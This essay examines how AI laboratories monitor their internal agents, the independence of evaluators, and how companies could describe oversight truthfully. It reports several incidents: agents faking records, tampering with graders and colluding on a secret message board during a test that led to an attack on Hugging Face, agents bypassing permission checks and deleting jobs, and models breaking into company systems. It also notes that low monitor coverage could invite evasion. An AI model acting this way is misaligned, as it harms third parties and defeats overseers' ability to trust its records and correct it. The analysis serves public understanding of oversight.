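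Chiodo therefore wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. An AI monitor could do this on a larger scale than any team of people. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced by having people evaluate random interactions, because doing so doesn't help them anticipate new problems. Both could be right, since a sample of everyday use can show how a model behaves now without revealing how it might behave in a new situation.

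Critics disagree with Amodei most strongly about independence. Chiodo fears that evaluators with a desk and a badge at the company would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects commercial and political interests to influence what the company removes from reports. Keeping evaluators outside the company would protect them from these pressures but give them less access to the people and systems they need to examine.

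Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, raises the different problem of who pays for evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how evaluators inside laboratories should work, which called for them to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traced links between the forum's members, AI companies, and charities whose donors have invested in those companies. People also move between these groups. For instance, a board member of METR was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

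Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether a reasonable outsider who learned of these links would trust the evaluators less, a test that METR itself uses for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that checked the oil companies. Many would probably object, even if every check were honest. The links don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding to please a company, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that they do.

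Nuclear power, from which Bak-Coleman thinks the idea borrows, suggests one possible answer. America's resident nuclear inspectors work for a government regulator, so neither the plant nor its investors choose or pay them. Government evaluators would reduce the funding problem but could still become too friendly with the staff. The public might not trust them either. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 63% of Americans thought that regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

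Replacing the human evaluators with an AI would solve very little of this. An AI doesn't form friendships, but someone still has to choose it, pay for it and decide which of its findings to publish.

### Has public doubt changed a rule on AI overseers?

None of the laws, guidance or research above documents a case in which public doubt blocked or shaped a rule on AI overseers. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because most of these sources were not written to find one. Article 14 is the most plausible candidate, since it requires human oversight and many people want human control. But its stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and lawmakers could have supported it for that reason without consulting polls. A record of lawmakers changing a clause on automated monitoring because the public objected would be much better evidence of public influence.

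Public doubt could become more influential after a serious accident. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly affected people's views on regulation. If an AI monitor missed something that harmed many people, voters who had never heard of AI overseers might want rules about them, and politicians would have a reason to act quickly. A laboratory that had relied on public indifference could then be legally required to put a person in a role it had already given to an AI.

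## How could laboratories describe AI oversight truthfully?

A truthful description of an AI monitor should leave people trusting it as much as its reliability warrants. Laboratories could test a description by asking readers how much misconduct they think the monitor catches, then comparing their answers with its measured performance. They can't judge a description by how reassured readers feel, because a truthful one should reduce trust among people who overrate the monitor.

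A company can describe its oversight falsely without knowing it. In August 2026 Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For eleven months, contractors who gave feedback on its models had used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, as rud.is explains, so no warning reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used another AI model to search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

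A true statement can also mislead. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on 7 April and discussed red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. Three days later the company amended it to make clear that the testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Readers of the first version could have thought the testers had attacked all of it.

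Omissions are harder to notice. A company can accurately describe the safeguards on its public models but not mention that its staff run similar models without them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told journalists in September that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models inside the laboratories. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has acknowledged that when its models broke into three companies' systems, they lacked the safety monitoring used on public versions.

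Anthropic explains that testers need a version of a model with fewer safeguards to measure its hacking skills. That justifies switching off a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but it is a weaker reason to do without a monitor that only alerts staff, because the alerts need not interfere with the test. In its July account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that watching the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

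### What laboratories publish about their monitors

To judge an AI monitor, a reader needs to know what it checks, which model does the checking, how much it misses, what people review and who can stop the agent. Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and a much shorter post about its safety work on 31 August. More people will probably read the post, but the Risk Report answers the questions more fully:

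| Question | The August post | The Risk Report, as rud.is describes it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor check? | "Most other forms" of internal agent use, after a recent expansion | Everything in one category of agent work, 0.2% of some other traffic and 0.02% of the rest |
| Which model checks it? | Unnamed monitors and classifiers | Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 |
| How much does it miss? | Examples of failures, especially in tests run by outside partners | A METR tester found several new weaknesses in three weeks, and Anthropic has fixed some of them |
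| What do people review? | Alerts from tests, and training exercises that an AI has flagged | About 50 cases a week |
| Who can stop the agent? | In the company's own tests, a classifier that ends the task | Controls that block some actions, while other monitors only read records afterwards |

The post's phrase "most other forms" is ambiguous because it refers to kinds of use rather than the amount of activity. A company could cover every kind by reading one record in 5,000 from each, so readers can't tell whether the monitor now reads nearly everything or very little. The post doesn't contradict the Risk Report, because the expansion came after the period the report covers. But the ambiguity matters because, according to rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all happened in the category of which the monitor read 0.2%.

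The public version of Anthropic's technical document, the *Risk Report* (2026), is also incomplete. It has separate sections on tests of the monitors and on their "important limitations", but Anthropic withheld the simple ways to disable monitoring.

Its accounts of particular failures may give readers a better idea of the monitoring than its overall verdict that the risk is "low". In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the monitors' coverage. The agent started more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

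Another of Anthropic's descriptions shows how a precise figure can mislead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm right after it responds, assigns a priority for human review, and explains its judgement in a sentence. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

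The summary of the work makes clear that Claude is being compared with another AI, but a news story could shorten the result to "Claude catches 94% of dangerous conversations". That would be wrong, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the stronger classifier missed. If the classifier catches 80% of them, Claude would catch 78% of those, or about 62% of the total (0.80 × 0.78), plus any that the classifier missed and Claude noticed. There must be some of these, since Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A laboratory could reduce the risk of misquotation by writing that the two systems "agree on" 94% of serious cases.

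OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, answers some of the same questions, including what the internal monitor reads and who can stop the work. It is harder to find out how much such a monitor misses. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. The tests measure the share of these invented attacks that a monitor catches, and real attacks may look different. According to Gioino, OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing in the Hugging Face attack, which was real.

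### METR's account of its AI analysts

A candid account of AI oversight came from outside the laboratories this year. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation of the Hugging Face attack for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often managed teams of other AI agents. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model.

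The investigators wrote that these AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to understand, so the investigators could check only some of it and expected that other errors remained.

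The analysts often adopted an agent's point of view, as in the "approval from the board" case described earlier. The attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The second, which offered the excuse, suggested the first had been too harsh.

The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. The model had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity during the attack, and reading about collusion might have encouraged it to collude. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one.

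Such warnings are most useful when readers can tell which findings they affect. Wijk and colleagues say their stories about individual agents may be too charitable, or may make the agents seem better coordinated than they were. Readers can be more confident that the transcripts cover most of the message board's activity, because the investigators looked for the agents that wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimate that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity.

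They also acknowledged how much a figure can depend on a definition. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, but earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50%. A company could truthfully publish whichever figure it preferred. The investigators also found 96 transcripts in which an agent had successfully tampered with the record, making it show one command while the agent ran another. They treated this as a minimum because the search had missed a case they already knew about.

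They still had a good reason to use AI. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have read that much material in the time available.

The investigators disclosed their dealings with OpenAI in similar detail. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, added one of their seven questions and could redact information that wasn't public. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages. They acknowledged that they had considered whether companies would invite investigators again when making some judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

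OpenAI could truthfully say that independent experts had investigated the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face, but a reader might wrongly conclude that they had approved OpenAI's safeguards. The investigation did not assess how effective those safeguards were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI released its own findings on the same day. METR's team had not seen or verified those findings.

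Anthropic should take similar care when describing METR's October review of part of its Risk Report. "METR reviewed our Risk Report" would be true, but it would make the review sound more thorough than it was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was "relatively lightweight", that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

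Anthropic also used AI to investigate its own incidents, and the AI missed one. After Anthropic reported the three break-ins in July, the office of Rep. Greg Casar of Texas asked in a letter whether the company could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that AI agents had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident.

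Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because a search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Anthropic sensibly wrote that it "found no other cases" rather than claiming there were none.

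### What happens when people learn the limits

Experiments on other subjects suggest that this much candour often reduces people's trust only slightly, although a company might fear losing that trust altogether. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal warnings rather than numerical ranges. A laboratory may therefore lose less trust by giving a monitor's error rate than by writing that "no system is perfect".

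Lower trust can also help people make better decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

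An accuracy figure has to be right because people respond to it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but that the effect could change once they saw how well the model performed. The public will almost never see an internal AI monitor at work, so people have little chance to correct an inflated figure.

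Disclosing a conflict of interest is a less reliable remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A laboratory should still disclose that it built both the agent and the monitor, but it shouldn't expect readers to work out how much less to trust the results, and an outside test would help them more.

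None of these experiments involved an AI that checks another AI. A laboratory could easily run one by showing different descriptions of the same monitor to random groups of people and asking each group how much misconduct they think the monitor catches.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company advertises that "our AI is monitored around the clock". A truthful replacement might read as follows, with figures invented for the example:

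> A second AI system, which we also built, checks a random quarter of the commands that our coding agents run inside the company. It does not check agents in security tests. It reads commands after they have run, so it can't prevent the first mistake. In October 2026 we gave it 100 examples of harmful commands and it missed 20. Because it checks only a quarter of commands, we expect it to catch about one harmful command in five, and perhaps fewer, because real ones may be harder to spot. Our staff read every case it flags, about 50 a week, and can shut down any agent. Nobody outside the company has tested this system.

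A monitor can run "around the clock" and still read only some of the commands, so the replacement gives the share it reads. It also includes an important exception, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's most serious incidents this summer both happened during security tests. "Our AI" could mean the company's public chatbot, its internal agents or both, so the replacement specifies which agents the monitor covers.

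The word "monitored" might make people picture a member of staff watching a screen, so the replacement begins with the second AI and describes separately what staff do. It includes "which we also built" because people may assume that the checker is independent. The sentence about reading commands after they have run makes clear that this monitor raises an alarm but doesn't block commands.

The statement gives the test result as a count, so readers can see how small the test was. If the monitor missed 20 of 100 examples, its true miss rate on examples of that kind is probably between about 13% and 29%. The company wrote the examples itself, so it warns that real cases may be harder.

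The most important figure is "one harmful command in five", because readers are unlikely to calculate it themselves. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful commands it reads, but reads only a quarter of them:

share caught overall = share read × share caught when read = 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

A company that published only the 80% would describe its test accurately but leave readers with an estimate four times too high. The calculation applies to single commands. If an agent ran ten harmful commands and the monitor's chances of catching each were independent, the monitor would catch at least one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice the figure would be lower, since a monitor that misses one command may well miss similar ones.

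The statement that staff can shut down any agent is worth including only if staff have the authority to do so and have practised it. The final sentence prevents people from assuming that an outsider has tested the system. Once an outsider has tested it, the company should name the tester and disclose any power to veto the results, as Jurkovic and colleagues did.

A longer technical document should give the monitor's name, its false-positive rate and the design of the test. The company would also need to update the statement whenever the monitor or its coverage changes. If the company had room for only one sentence, it could write: "A second AI spot-checks a quarter of our coding agents' commands, and our staff review what it flags." This leaves out the miss rate, but it doesn't suggest that the AI or the staff check every command.

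### Alarm, attackers and lawsuits

Candour can produce alarming headlines. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and had raised the estimate as a precaution. A rival that publishes no estimate avoids such headlines, so a candid company may be at a disadvantage even if its readers react calmly. But The Next Web noted that press coverage of the Risk Report mostly led with the changed rating rather than the missing bioweapon filters, so a serious admission can also attract little attention.

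Some alarm may be justified, and a company shouldn't try to remove it by hiding the reason for it. A comparison can help people judge how serious the problem is. Catching one harmful command in five sounds poor, but readers would judge it differently if they knew how many the company's staff would catch without the AI.

The concern about helping attackers is stronger, because the attackers may include AI agents that read published work about their own overseers. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents had to break into software and retrieve a secret code. They soon worked out how to generate the code without breaking in, but they concluded from a published paper about the test that an AI grader would read their records and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to fake the records or tamper with the grader, and that search led to the attack.

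According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have cheated just by submitting the code. Agents that believed in a stronger check still cheated, and did so in more elaborate ways. This suggests that a company may not deter misconduct by making its monitoring sound stronger than it is.

A laboratory can publish a monitor's overall coverage and miss rate without explaining how to evade it. Exact figures for each type of activity are riskier, since an agent or employee who knew that the monitor read only 0.2% of some traffic might misbehave there. The laboratory could give those figures to an outside reviewer, who would tell the public whether the withheld details would change a reader's overall view of the monitoring. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes such a statement about OpenAI's redactions.

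Lawyers may also advise a company to reveal as little as possible, because an admitted weakness can become evidence against it. They have some reason to worry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not found that either company misled anyone.

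However, vague reassurance carries legal risks too. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company can deceive customers by omitting information, if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. For example, a customer could reasonably take "monitored around the clock" to mean that the monitor reads everything, even though the phrase contains no number to disprove. Precise claims are risky only if the company can't support them. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53%.

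The legal risk creates an unfair incentive if companies that disclose problems face more trouble than those that keep quiet. Wijk and colleagues worried that this could discourage voluntary disclosure. If regulators required every laboratory to publish the same few figures about its monitors, candid laboratories would no longer stand out for having weaknesses.

Describing its monitors more accurately can't answer criticism of what a company does. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and counted more than 1,000 signatures by the 24th. According to The Next Web, the statement's main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. People may rely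 on a promise about future conduct as much as on a description of a monitor. A company that promises to stop an agent or a training run if its monitoring fails should therefore also explain who can withdraw the promise and how much notice the public would get.
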